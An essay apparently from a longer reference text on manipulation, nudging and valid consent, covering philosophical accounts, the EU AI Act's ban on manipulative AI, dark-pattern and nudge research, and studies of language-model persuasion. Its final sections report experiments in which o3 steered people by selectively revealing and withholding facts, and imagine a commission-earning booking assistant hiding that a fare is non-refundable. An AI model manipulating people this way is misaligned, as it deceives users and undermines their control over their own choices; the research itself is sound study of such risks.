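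Some writers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, and the sulking man clearly fits that definition. Faden and Beauchamp, with Nancy King, give the example of a patient who takes a drug because his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he refuses. He could say no, but it would be awkward. The definition does not cover misdirection, as when a salesman chats about football so that a customer will overlook a fee. Most writers who discuss pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

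Joel Rudinow combined these ideas in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers more cases but doesn't explain why such different tactics both count as manipulation. Robert Noggle argues that both work by inducing a mistake. Someone who gives in to nagging, for example, makes the mistake of acting against her better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work. He thinks people call an influence manipulative when it resembles operating a machine, and that this resemblance is a matter of degree.

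Anne Barnhill suggests that ethicists can often leave the definition of manipulation open and ask which feature of an influence is troubling. This approach is sensible for consent, since lying and sulking may affect its validity differently even if both are manipulation.

### Invalid, or valid but wrongly obtained

In a story by Mandava and Millum, Dr Khan is recruiting patients at his hospital for a trial of a blood-pressure drug, and too few are joining. A colleague tells him to use the "white coat effect" by asking the patients himself instead of leaving it to staff, because these patients do not like saying no to doctors. Khan would have a nurse show them into his office and keep them waiting, as though it were a privilege to see him. He would then put on his coat and stethoscope and sit behind his desk to ask them.

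Khan would tell no lies and make no threats. Mandava and Millum conclude that his patients could validly consent, but that he would wrong them by recruiting them this way. They use "manipulation" for any influence that disrespects a person's autonomy without coercion. They argue that manipulation invalidates consent only if it deceives the person about facts relevant to the decision, as when a seller passes off a broken bicycle as working.

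Mandava and Millum call Khan's method motivational manipulation, which makes someone act on a desire that he would reject as a reason if he thought about it. They compare it with a Hare Krishna member who gives a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. The passer-by has no interest in supporting the movement, but she pays because she feels bad about walking away with the flower. She knows what he is asking for and could leave. Mandava and Millum point out that she could not legitimately demand the money back after thinking it over.

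A lie can also get someone into a situation without misleading him about the choice he faces there. For example, Peter invites John to an expensive restaurant and then pretends to have forgotten his wallet. When John pays for them both, he knows what is happening and could instead pay only for his own meal and leave. Mandava and Millum conclude that Peter has wronged John but not robbed him.

In their view, such manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, meaning that other reasons may outweigh the moral reason against it. A researcher may use it only if the benefit is great enough and she has no less objectionable way to achieve it. They cite a district in northern Ghana where researchers could not work without local chiefs' approval. That approval may put pressure on people to join, but a sufficiently important study could still go ahead. Khan's trial probably does not meet this standard. If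 it offered patients large benefits, he could expect to recruit them by presenting the facts plainly.

This argument's weak point is its test of control. Mandava and Millum take the test from coercion, where the victim has no reasonable alternative. Motivational manipulation leaves a person's alternatives unchanged, so it passes the test almost automatically. But Khan's method works by making it hard for patients to refuse, and some timid patients might find refusing him harder than resisting a mild threat. In later work, described earlier, Millum and Bromwich treat illegitimate control as a matter of degree. By that standard, most of Khan's patients have probably given valid consent and a few may not have. Khan cannot tell which, so he has good reason to let someone else ask and to give patients time to decide at home.

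Researchers use knowledge of people's biases to recruit trial participants. Al and colleagues (2023), in *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment*, discuss a Facebook advertisement for a trial of ways to help pregnant women stop smoking. It told readers that more than 2,000 future mothers had already visited the trial's website, which appeals to people's tendency to copy others. Al and colleagues argue that such methods can be acceptable, at least with people who are not especially vulnerable, and that researchers should disclose them to ethics committees. Merz (2023), in *A response to Al et al. Trials 2023;24:233*, calls this an affront to voluntariness that brings the ethics of the marketplace into medical research. The advertisement seems fairly harmless if the figure was true, since it only asked women to find out more. Merz's objection would be stronger if researchers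 used the same appeal when asking women to sign a consent form.

### Three tests for a nudge

The advertisement is a nudge, a change in how someone presents options that predictably shifts choices without removing any of them or greatly changing their cost. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term, describe a school cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. They wanted nudges to leave people better off by their own standards. Hurshman (2025) notes in *Nudging as informing* that doctors can also nudge patients by choosing the order in which they describe treatments or the words they use for the risks.

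In the standard example of a framing effect, a surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent mortality rate. The two statements are logically equivalent, but patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the first. If a surgeon chooses the survival figure because she expects it to persuade her patient, and he agrees, is his consent valid?

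Kiener draws three tests from the wider debate about when nudging is permissible:

- **Transparency:** people can recognise the nudge. Some writers require that they notice the particular nudge, while others accept a general announcement that an institution uses nudges.
- **Easy resistibility:** people can choose otherwise without unusual effort or psychological skill.
- **Rationality:** the nudge does not subvert people's reasoning or exploit irrationality that is already there.

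The survival figure does poorly on the first two tests if the patient has never heard of framing effects, because he can hardly resist an influence he doesn't notice. Writers disagree about whether it passes the third. Kiener argues that even a clear result would not settle whether the patient's consent is valid, since consent can be valid when a nudge fails all three tests and invalid when a nudge passes them all.

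In Kiener's first case, adapted from a real one, Betty has early cervical cancer that surgery would almost certainly cure. She refuses because she feels well and because she is prejudiced against her doctor, who is black. She regards white men from her own religious community as almost infallible, so the doctor asks a nurse who is one of them to tell her only that she should take the medical evidence seriously and then decide for herself. The arrangement works through her prejudice, and she neither knows about it nor could have resisted it. But she then studies the evidence, realises what she has missed and chooses surgery for that reason. Kiener concludes that her consent is valid, but concedes that it might not have been if she had simply deferred to the nurse.

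In Kiener's other case, Alan publicly claims that everyone has a duty to volunteer for medical research but has never volunteered himself. Carl, a researcher with a grudge against him, arranges to appear on the same live television show and asks Alan in front of the audience to join his trial. Alan sees exactly what Carl is doing and, as an experienced interviewee, could easily dodge the question, but he is tired and says yes. The nudge passes all three tests, yet Kiener considers Alan's consent invalid because Carl set a trap for him and broke a researcher's duty not to sabotage a volunteer's decision.

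The case for valid consent is stronger for Betty than for Alan. The nurse affected what Betty paid attention to, but she agreed because of the medical facts. Alan's situation is much like John's at the restaurant, and Mandava and Millum would presumably say that Carl wronged him but obtained valid consent. They discuss a similar trick, in which someone lures a colleague to the break room with a false promise of cake and then asks him for a donation in front of others. Kiener accepts that methods like Carl's might leave consent valid outside medicine, but argues for a stricter standard where people's bodies are at stake. Carl could remove much of the doubt by asking Alan again in private the next day.

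### Justifying a nudge to the person nudged

Kiener replaces the three tests with one. A nudge invalidates medical consent if and only if the doctor could not justify it to the patient. The patient need not ask for a justification, but the doctor must have a good answer if he were to ask why she was allowed to obtain his consent in that way. Her answer must respect the claims he has against her as his doctor, so good overall results are not enough.

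He divides these claims into three principles. A doctor must honour her patient's trust, which means doing nothing that the patient would justifiably resent if he found out, and not abusing her greater power. She must respect his right to pursue his own idea of a good life. And she must help him decide without illegitimately controlling his decision. The old tests keep a smaller role. For example, a nudge that is hard to resist often controls the patient illegitimately, but a nudge can have one of these features without the other, as in the sofa case.

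In one of Kiener's examples, a patient refuses vaccination because she believes a series of conspiracy theories. Her doctor asks whether anti-vaccine propaganda might itself be a Russian or Chinese plot to weaken Americans' health. If the question makes her see that she has been believing things without good grounds, it has helped her to decide, and her consent is valid. If she merely adopts the new theory and the doctor encourages her, her consent is invalid, even though the vaccine is good for her.

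The result of this test also depends on why the surgeon mentions only the survival rate. Her patient could accept the explanation "You were panicking, and I wanted you to take in how good the odds are," but not that she wanted to fill an empty place on her operating list. The wording and the odds are the same in both cases, but in the second she has used his trust for her own ends.

That flexibility makes the test harder to apply, because nobody can use it without first knowing what the two people owe each other. Doctors have well-established duties, but a website's duties to its visitors are much less settled. Kiener says that other relationships would need other principles. His test also recognises fewer cases of valid but wrongly obtained consent, since a doctor who wrongfully influences a patient's decision usually cannot justify that influence to the patient. Dr Khan could hardly justify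 his performance to the patients in his office, so their consent would be invalid for Kiener but valid for Mandava and Millum. Mandava and Millum's answer seems more natural for minor pressure. A patient who agreed partly because Khan looked impressive has a complaint about how Khan treated him, but it would be odd for him to say that Khan's staff assaulted him when they took his blood pressure.

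### Framing and trivial influences

In *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, Director takes a more permissive view and rejects each reason he considers for thinking that framing invalidates consent. He argues that framing does not deceive, because the alternative wordings contain the same information, and that the speaker does not have to reveal that he is using framing. A furniture salesman who truthfully says that 90 per cent of his sofas last more than five years need not add that he chose this wording because it sells more sofas. If such choices of wording invalidated consent, many ordinary purchases would not be consensual.

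The argument about deception is incomplete, because people can mislead with true statements. A surgeon might cheerfully tell a patient "90 per cent survival" when she can see he has not realised that he might die. She is withholding something from him, even though he could work out the 10 per cent risk of death himself. But a patient who understands both possibilities has not been deceived merely because the surgeon mentioned one of them first.

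Director also argues that doctors can't avoid framing. They have to state the risk in some form, and if they give both figures, one has to come first. He argues that if every available wording manipulates the patient, the doctor can't use manipulation as a reason to prefer one over another, and should choose the one that helps the patient get what he wants. Critics compare this with a passenger on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people and uses this as a chance to push a rival for a job out of the door. Director replies that the passenger acts wrongly because he harms his rival, so the example counts only against harmful nudges. This is a fair defence of choosing a helpful wording, but it does not show that the choice leaves the patient in control. Since some framing is inevitable, a doctor could instead look for the wording that distorts least, which may not be the one most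 likely to produce a "yes".

The objection that Director takes most seriously comes from the philosopher Jason Hanna, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A patient agrees to surgery on hearing that 90 per cent survive, but would have refused on hearing that 10 per cent die.
2. Both are morally relevant descriptions of the same operation.
3. Because he agreed under one relevant description, there are strong grounds for saying that he waived his right against the surgeon.
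4. Because he would have refused under the other, there are equally strong grounds for saying that he kept it.
5. So his actual choice cannot settle whether the surgeon may operate.

Director rejects the fourth step because people often agree for trivial reasons, such as a good mood or a new partner's cologne, and their agreement still counts. He imagines a waiter who refuses to bring a customer the salad she ordered because she would have chosen steak if he had mentioned that instead. The waiter is plainly wrong, since her order stands even if she would have made a different one. Director adds that competent adults keep their authority over their own lives even when they are inconsistent, and that denying this assumes the paternalism in dispute.

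This is a good answer to Hanna but a weaker one to someone who objects to control, because the waiter did not mention the salad to make the customer choose it. A surgeon who picks a figure for its effect does intend to influence the decision. Still, her influence is slight if the patient knows that he may die and that he can refuse. Framing by itself therefore seems a poor reason to call consent invalid, unless the doctor uses it to keep the patient from understanding the risk or to benefit herself at his expense.

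### Whether a nudge can be truthful

Simkulet, in *Nudging, informed consent and bullshit*, argues that nudging is incompatible with telling patients the truth. He relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. A liar cares about the truth enough to hide it, but a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, only what it gets people to think or do. Simkulet gives the example of Emily, who has not read *Of Mice and Men* and fills her book report with remarks about the strong and the weak in the hope of a good grade. Gelfand, in *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge*, sets out Simkulet's argument in steps:

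1. If a doctor seeks consent in a way that is inconsistent with telling the truth, the consent is invalid.
2. Bullshitting is inconsistent with telling the truth.
3. So a doctor who bullshits while seeking consent makes it invalid.
4. Nudging is bullshitting.
5. So a doctor who nudges while seeking consent makes it invalid.

The conclusion covers fewer cases than it appears to. Simkulet does not count recommendations or appropriate framing as nudges, because they give patients reasons. If a doctor recommends the rabies vaccine, her patient learns that it is by far the better option. Wording that leaves a patient suitably worried about a serious risk helps him understand it, while soothing words that hide the danger fail to inform him. So a surgeon who quotes the survival rate may not be nudging in Simkulet's sense.

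Simkulet mainly criticizes a method that Shlomo Cohen has defended. A doctor deliberately gives a patient a great deal of relevant information, expecting him to lose patience and choose an acceptable option before she reaches the ones she thinks are worse. Simkulet objects that although everything she says is true, she says it to make him stop listening.

Gelfand denies the first and fourth steps. He challenges the first with the case of Dr Manuel, whose patient Drew does not seem to grasp how serious his cancer is. To get his attention, she tells him that chemotherapy will probably give him only three months to live. Once he is listening, she admits that she exaggerated and gives the true figure of six to eight months. Drew then chooses chemotherapy. Gelfand concludes that a doctor can lie while seeking consent and still obtain it validly. This is right, but Dr Manuel corrected the lie before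 Drew decided, so the example does not show that he could have validly consented while he still believed it.

In another of Gelfand's examples, the doctor never corrects her lie. Dr Benson's patient James keeps joking while she explains his options, so she tells him that a cousin of hers died of the same cancer within two months. She had actually read about the patient in a case study. James starts listening and decides based on accurate information. The lie affected his attention and not his view of the treatments, so his case is like Betty's. He might resent the lie if he found out, but it is hard to see how it invalidates his consent to chemotherapy.

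Gelfand disputes the fourth step, arguing that a doctor can intend both to inform her patient and to steer him. Some patients stop listening once they hear of a treatment that sounds good enough, so a doctor who knows this may describe the best treatment first. She wants her patient to believe what she says about it because that belief will lead him to choose it. Emily, by contrast, would be content if her teacher believed nothing about the novel, as long as she got the grade. People often combine the two purposes in one statement, although Simkulet doubts that this is possible. For example, a mother who shouts "Car!" to make her child jump back also cares very much whether there is a car.

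Simkulet's argument therefore fails as a general claim about nudges, though he is right about doctors who exhaust their patients into agreement. A doctor who hopes her patient will not hear about an option is failing to disclose it, whether or not this counts as bullshit. The same criticism applies to a company that makes its terms long so that customers give up reading them.

Gelfand also proposes a remedy, the meta-nudge, in which the doctor tells the patient how a nudge might affect him. She might explain that people who think about survival rates are more likely to agree to surgery. He cites experiments by Hans-Peter Erb and colleagues on priming, where a cue affects people's later choices without their realising it. Drawing attention to the cue could cancel or even reverse its effect. Gelfand knows of no study that tested this on nudges, and Director doubts that it would work, because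 there is little evidence that teaching people about their biases removes them. Even if the warning does not change the patient's choice, he learns what the doctor is doing and can object or ask for another opinion.

Others would keep nudges away from the moment of consent. Ploug and Holm, in *Doctors, Patients, and Nudging in the Clinical Context*, suggest that nudging and informed consent are valuable in different domains of interaction. Simkulet does not object to dentists who send reminders and hand out free toothbrushes. These nudges may improve people's health, and nobody treats them as consent to an operation.

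### The ban in the EU AI Act

European law now contains its own test for manipulation by AI systems. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. It bans a practice that meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
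3. The objective or the effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. It does so in a way that causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The techniques on the list correspond to two of the philosophical accounts, since subliminal messages bypass reason and deception is trickery. The European Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments led to manipulative and deceptive ones being added. The Act does not define manipulation, so it is unclear how far the ban covers open pressure, such as constant nagging by a chatbot.

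The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, although the Act uses the word "purposefully". This is because an effect is enough to meet the third condition. It matters for AI because a system trained to increase sales could learn that false countdown timers work, even if no employee asked for them.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban, but they do not bind courts or companies. They first appeared on 4 February 2025, and the final version is dated 29 July. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines do not treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself. An advertiser breaks the law only if its system uses one of the listed techniques and meets the remaining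 conditions. Following the EU's data protection law and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, can also help a company show that it complies with the ban.

The fourth condition resembles Dougherty's idea of a deal-breaker because it depends on what the person would otherwise have decided. A framing effect could satisfy it. But the ban also requires significant harm, which makes it much narrower than any of the philosophical tests for valid consent. If an AI system tricked a patient into an operation that was good for him, it might not violate Article 5(1)(a), even though his consent would be invalid.

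Small losses may also fall outside the ban. Suppose the travel site in Ana's case used an AI system to identify customers who would overlook a pre-ticked insurance box. Ana would not have validly consented to buy the policy, but a court would probably not regard a loss of, say, twenty euros as significant harm.

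## How strongly design and AI persuasion move people's choices

The pre-ticked insurance box affects Ana's consent only if people like her would leave it ticked without wanting the insurance. Researchers can measure such effects by showing people different versions of a request and comparing how many agree to each. The comparison shows how many decisions a design changed, but usually not which ones. Whether the changed decisions still count as valid consent depends on the tests of control and justification in the previous section.

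### Handing over an unlocked phone

A polite request can be much harder to refuse than people expect. Sommers and Bohns (2024) found in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* that 92 per cent of people complied with a request for an intrusive search, while only 27 per cent of those who imagined the request said they would.

In the original version of the experiment, a student in everyday clothes asked each American undergraduate who came to a laboratory to unlock their phone and hand it over before the study began. The student explained only that the phone had to leave the room for a moment "to check for some things". Of 103 participants, 100 gave up their phones, and two voiced unease or objection. Another 100 undergraduates imagined the same request from the same person. About 28 per cent of them thought they would comply, and 14 per cent thought a reasonable person would.

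Sommers and Bohns tested whether participants complied because they didn't know they could refuse. They told some people that they had a right to say no and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment. Most of the people who were told this believed it, but 83 per cent of the group still handed over their phones, compared with 90 per cent of those who weren't told. With only about 50 people in each group, chance could explain the difference, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from telling people they could refuse. The experiment does show that people can know they are free to refuse and still find it difficult.

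These results do not show that the agreements were invalid. Nobody threatened the students, and some may have been happy to lend a phone to a university researcher. On a seven-point scale that combined how free, comfortable and unpressured they felt, students who faced the real request averaged 3.3, while those who imagined it expected to score 4.1. The scores suggest some pressure but do not show how many students would rather have refused. The vagueness of the request is a separate problem, because a student who lets someone "check for some things" has given very little permission to read her messages.

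The experiments cast more doubt on judgments of consent made from outside. Courts, ethics committees and philosophers often ask whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse, and observers who only imagine the situation tend to say yes too readily. This also makes Kiener's test of easy resistibility hard to apply just by imagining a case. Sommers and Bohns found the same gap when the request was to search people's bags, when the sample was more representative, and when people were paid for accurate predictions.

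Police searches fit the pattern. During six months of 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 motorists for permission to search them, and all but three agreed. People offered a cash bonus for guessing the share who agreed put it at about 65 per cent on average. Motorists have more reason than students to fear refusing, so their near-unanimous agreement is weak evidence that they wanted to be searched. Bohns argues in *How Psychology Could Change the Way We Understand Consent* (Behavioral Scientist) that psychologists should study whether people feel they have consented, even where the law has decided that they did. Someone whose consent to a search was legally valid may still feel violated and trust the police less.

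### Cookie banners

Refusing a website should be less awkward than refusing an experimenter in person, but the website's designers can decide where the refusal button goes. Deceptive designs, also called dark patterns, are interface features that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Researchers have studied them most closely in cookie banners, which ask visitors to let a site and its partners store data on their devices and track them.

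The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to tracking to be free, informed and given by a clear affirmative act, and a pre-ticked box does not count. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined the consent banners on 680 popular British websites. They checked whether consent was explicit, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether optional boxes started out unticked. Only 11.8 per cent of the sites passed all three checks. Among sites that listed the companies involved, the median list had 315 names. Where sites described those companies, reading the descriptions would have taken about half an hour on average.

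Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted consent notices into the websites they visited during ordinary browsing. Each person saw eight designs, four times each. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the share of answers that accepted tracking by 22 to 23 percentage points. Users could still refuse by opening another page, but 93 per cent of interactions never went beyond the first. Listing the purposes or companies on the first page lowered acceptance by between 8 and 20 points. Whether the notice blocked the page or sat in a banner made no difference to acceptance, although people ignored the banners more often.

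After the experiment, the researchers showed participants their answers and asked whether these matched their ideal preferences. Eleven disagreed at least somewhat. People whose answers differed from their ideals most often blamed the design of the notices, and others said they feared the site would stop working. The follow-up helps because a shift in acceptance does not by itself show which answer people prefer. People might accept tracking they dislike because the "reject" button is missing, or refuse tracking they don't mind because the button is prominent. The complaints suggest that a missing button led at least some participants to accept tracking they disliked.

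The sample was small, and most of the participants were young and had degrees. Christine Utz and colleagues ran much larger experiments, with over 80,000 users according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023). Nouwens and colleagues report that Utz's team found that acceptance rose from 0.16 per cent to 83.55 per cent when the options were already selected. If almost nobody ticks a box but most people leave it ticked, the tick is practically no evidence of what they want. Many users who leave a pre-ticked box alone probably do not know that they are consenting, so they fail even Millum and Bromwich's modest test of understanding. The same is probably true of travellers who buy insurance through a pre-ticked box.

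A user who presses "accept" because refusing takes two more clicks is a harder case. She knows she is agreeing, and the obstacle is tiny. Mandava and Millum would probably say that she consents validly but that the site's operator treats her badly. Her complaint is stronger if the operator also doesn't disclose what it will do with her data, or knows that she will not find out.

### A data-protection plan that few people wanted

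Cookie banners provide limited evidence because users may care so little about tracking that almost anything can tip the decision. The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz therefore tested deceptive design on a purchase in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Strahilevitz 2022). Participants, chosen to resemble the adult American population online, filled in a survey about privacy. The researchers then falsely told them that they had been identified and signed up for a data-protection plan, which would cost a monthly fee after a free trial. At the end, the researchers explained the deception.

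One group could accept or decline the plan. A second group saw mildly deceptive screens that offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options". Anyone who chose "Other options" then had to select a statement such as "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history". A third group saw the same screens, but those who still declined had to sit through up to three more pages of information with ten-second countdowns and then answer another prompt asking them to confirm.

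| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals | Felt freedom to refuse (7 = perfectly free) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% | 6.2 |
| Mildly deceptive | 26% | 25% | 5.8 |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% | 4.7 |

The mild version more than doubled acceptance but barely changed how free people felt, and it made them no angrier than the plain choice did. A test of validity based on whether people felt pressured would therefore miss most of its effect. If the screens put off nobody who would otherwise have accepted, the design caused more than half of the acceptances in that group. But nobody can tell which ones, since the people who would have accepted anyway pressed the same button. The company has much the same problem as Dr Khan, who could not tell which of his patients had agreed because of his white coat.

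A second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested individual techniques. Strahilevitz reports that half of the participants saw the question "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" A third of them answered yes, which signed them up, but only half of those people later said that they had accepted. The others did not know what they had agreed to, or that they had agreed to anything. This is the clearest failure of consent in these experiments because it does not depend on a disputed theory of manipulation. Someone who thinks she is refusing has not consented on any of the accounts described earlier, except perhaps one that looks only at outward signs. A company that wrote the question to confuse her could hardly rely on those signs.

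Other participants saw the price only in small grey print, or read that just three trial memberships were left and that the offer would expire in 60 seconds. These techniques are easy to condemn because they deceive people about facts that matter to the decision. Raising the price from $8.99 to $38.99 a month lowered acceptance only from 19.8 to 17.3 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The first month was free, and nearly three quarters of participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it. Strahilevitz suspects that far fewer would have cancelled.

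Less educated people were more susceptible. Among those with no more than a high-school diploma, deceptive design raised acceptance from 7.2 to 17.8 per cent, while among graduates it rose from 17.8 to 22 per cent. In a later experiment by Strahilevitz and others, more than 1,700 people signed up for a realistic but fake streaming service and made six privacy choices. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* reports, however, that several deceptive designs worked on rich and poor people at all levels of education, and even on participants whom the researchers had told to protect their privacy as much as possible. This counters a common defence of these designs, that users who give up their data do not care about it.

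California's legal rule is much simpler than the philosophers' conclusions. As Strahilevitz notes, the state's privacy statute provides that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent." The law defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. It does not require fraud, so it can cover obstruction and nagging, which are seldom fraudulent.

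Strahilevitz proposes a principle of symmetry for applying such rules. If a company asks "Are you sure?" when someone declines, it should ask the same when someone accepts, and if it advertises how many people joined, it should show just as prominently how many did not. He allows exceptions for options that few people would want. A regulator can check a screen for symmetry without knowing anyone's state of mind, but the approach can also invalidate the agreement of a user who wanted the service all along. That seems acceptable when the company can easily ask again with a fair screen.

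### The dispute over average nudges

Deceptive designs are among the strongest ways to influence a choice without threats. The evidence on nudges in general is much less settled. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 450 results from over 200 studies with about 2.1 million participants. It estimated an average effect of *d* = 0.45, although later critics quote the figure as 0.43. Here *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. An effect of this size is conventionally considered small to medium.

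That average may be too high because researchers and journals are more likely to publish successful trials. If ten teams test a useless nudge and only the two that got positive results by chance publish them, a reader will conclude that it works. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many results are missing, and the average fell to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

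The title of Maier's paper is easy to misread. For nudges as a whole, the corrected data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as they fitted a real one. Maier and colleagues found strong evidence against an average effect for nudges that change only how options are described. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change how options are arranged, though Szaszi and colleagues single out defaults as one of the few kinds that can be expected to work consistently. In the argument about surgeons who quote survival rates, a change of wording will often make less difference than philosophers assume, but we cannot tell from an average over many kinds of information how any one sentence affects a frightened patient.

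Some nudges could still change people's choices even if the true average effect were zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that 91 per cent of the published estimates were positive. The corrected averages are near zero because the statistical models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which implies that for every nudge that works well there is another that backfires and was never published. Perhaps most nudges do very little and a few do a great deal, in which case fewer failures are missing from the published record. The published data are not enough to tell which is right. Using a method without the bell-curve assumption, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 among positive results, with a wide margin of error. But the average of any varied set of effects is positive once the negative ones are left out, so this figure can't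 be used to predict the effect of an untested nudge.

The blog Data Colada goes further and argues that the original and corrected averages are both meaningless because they combine results that cannot sensibly be compared. Replication Index gives an example from a cafeteria where customers ate more when portions were larger. The effect was 3.08 when researchers measured how much of the main dish people ate, mainly because so many customers finished it, but about 0.80 when they counted the calories in the whole meal.

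Trials run by governments avoid much of this problem. *RCTs to scale*, by DellaVigna and Linos, collected every trial conducted by two large American nudge units, teams that test such methods in public services. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge increased take-up by 1.4 percentage points. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* gives an average of 8.7 points for trials in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, which low statistical power made worse. The nudge units' figure is probably the better guide to what a typical letter or reminder achieves. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about a broader group of methods, including financial incentives. Its average effect across 269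 meta-analyses fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction.

An increase of 1.4 percentage points means that the nudge changed the decision of roughly one person in 70. If a hospital uses a typical nudge to recruit patients for a trial, most of those who join would have joined anyway, and there is little reason to doubt their consent. But a company can test dozens of screens on its customers and keep the one that gets the most agreement. The average effect of all the nudges researchers have tried is a poor guide to the effect of that screen, and the experiments on cookie banners and data-protection plans are a better one.

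Gelfand proposes that doctors tell patients how a nudge might affect them, but some evidence suggests that these warnings would rarely change a decision. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that nudges work about equally well whether or not people know about them. It also reports that a nudge's effect depends on whether people already wanted the option it promotes. This is more reassuring, because a nudge that mainly helps people do what they already wanted takes little control away from them.

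### Persuasion by language models

A chatbot can respond to each person's objections, unlike a screen that shows everyone the same words. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, studied how this affects people's beliefs, using OpenAI's GPT-5 as the persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with the model, and rated it again. The model argued for the statement if the first rating was 50 or below, and against it otherwise. People in a control group discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

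In one part of the study, 106 people each chose a real decision they were facing, which the researchers turned into a statement such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." GPT-5 moved these people's views significantly more than unrelated conversations did. It also moved people's views on general topics and in spoken conversations, though those tests had only 32 and 24 participants, respectively.

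The model argued against each person's initial inclination, whatever it was. Someone inclined to stay in her job would have heard reasons to leave, and vice versa. The shifts are therefore poor evidence that people came closer to the right decision for them. They are not evidence of manipulation either, because many decisions have good arguments on both sides, and a person who changes her mind after hearing one has been given a reason. Determining whether people were manipulated would require checking what the model told them and whether it was true.

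Averages also hide how differently people respond. When Moore and colleagues grouped participants by how their ratings changed during the conversation, about half had hardly changed their ratings. The others' ratings shifted by about 44 points out of 100 on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. The grouping exaggerates the contrast because it sorted people by how their ratings changed. The drift matters more for consent, because a system that asks for a decision when its arguments have just had their greatest effect may get a "yes" that the same person would not give a few minutes later.

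The researchers also found that the model's appeals to authority were associated with smaller shifts, both in this experiment and in 750 conversations from an earlier one, so a chatbot may gain little by imitating the authority that Dr Khan's white coat conveys. But the researchers didn't control when the model appealed to authority, and it may have done so mainly with people who were already resisting.

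None of these people left a job or signed anything. A changed opinion is not yet a decision to agree, and opinions probably change more easily, because moving a slider commits a person to nothing. However, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which language models influenced purchases, charitable donations and business decisions, and others in which they persuaded people better than humans did.

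Moore and Cooper's own experiments more closely resemble the situation of someone whose adviser wants a particular answer. A persuader had to convince another player to choose the persuader's favourite of three policy proposals. The persuader knew all the effects of each proposal, but the other player knew only some. In the first two experiments, the researchers designed the game so that the player would choose the persuader's favourite after learning two particular facts but reject it after learning everything. To win, the persuader had to reveal some facts and withhold others.

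Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI model. Against a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find this out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well either way. In two other experiments, real people took the program's place, acting out values assigned by the researchers in one and keeping their own in the other. o3 outperformed the human persuaders in both, and its advantage was statistically significant when it could see what the other person knew and valued. The researchers conclude that o3 can persuade people through rhetoric, without carefully working out what is in their minds.

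If the choice had been a request for consent, the winning strategy would have been a clear case of what Bromwich and Millum call illegitimate control. A booking assistant that earns commission might do the same by telling Ana that a fare is cheap and includes a bag, but not that it is non-refundable. The experiments do not measure how often commercial assistants behave like this, and players who are pretending to hold someone else's values have little to lose by giving in. But the experiments do show that a model given a goal and an information advantage can influence people's choices effectively. GPT-5 and o3 are no longer the strongest models, so these results may understate what current systems could do.

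### AI systems that explain a procedure and ask for consent

The same abilities could improve consent. Medical ethicists have discussed a hypothetical chatbot called Consent-GPT, which would explain an operation to a patient, answer her questions and seek her agreement. Hospitals often leave this conversation to a junior doctor who is short of time and may never have performed the operation. A chatbot can explain a risk repeatedly without rushing, in the patient's best language. It could have shown Vincent a picture of the wide biopsy needle before he agreed to the biopsy. It could also ask patients to describe the procedure in their own words and correct any mistakes, which a simplified form cannot do.

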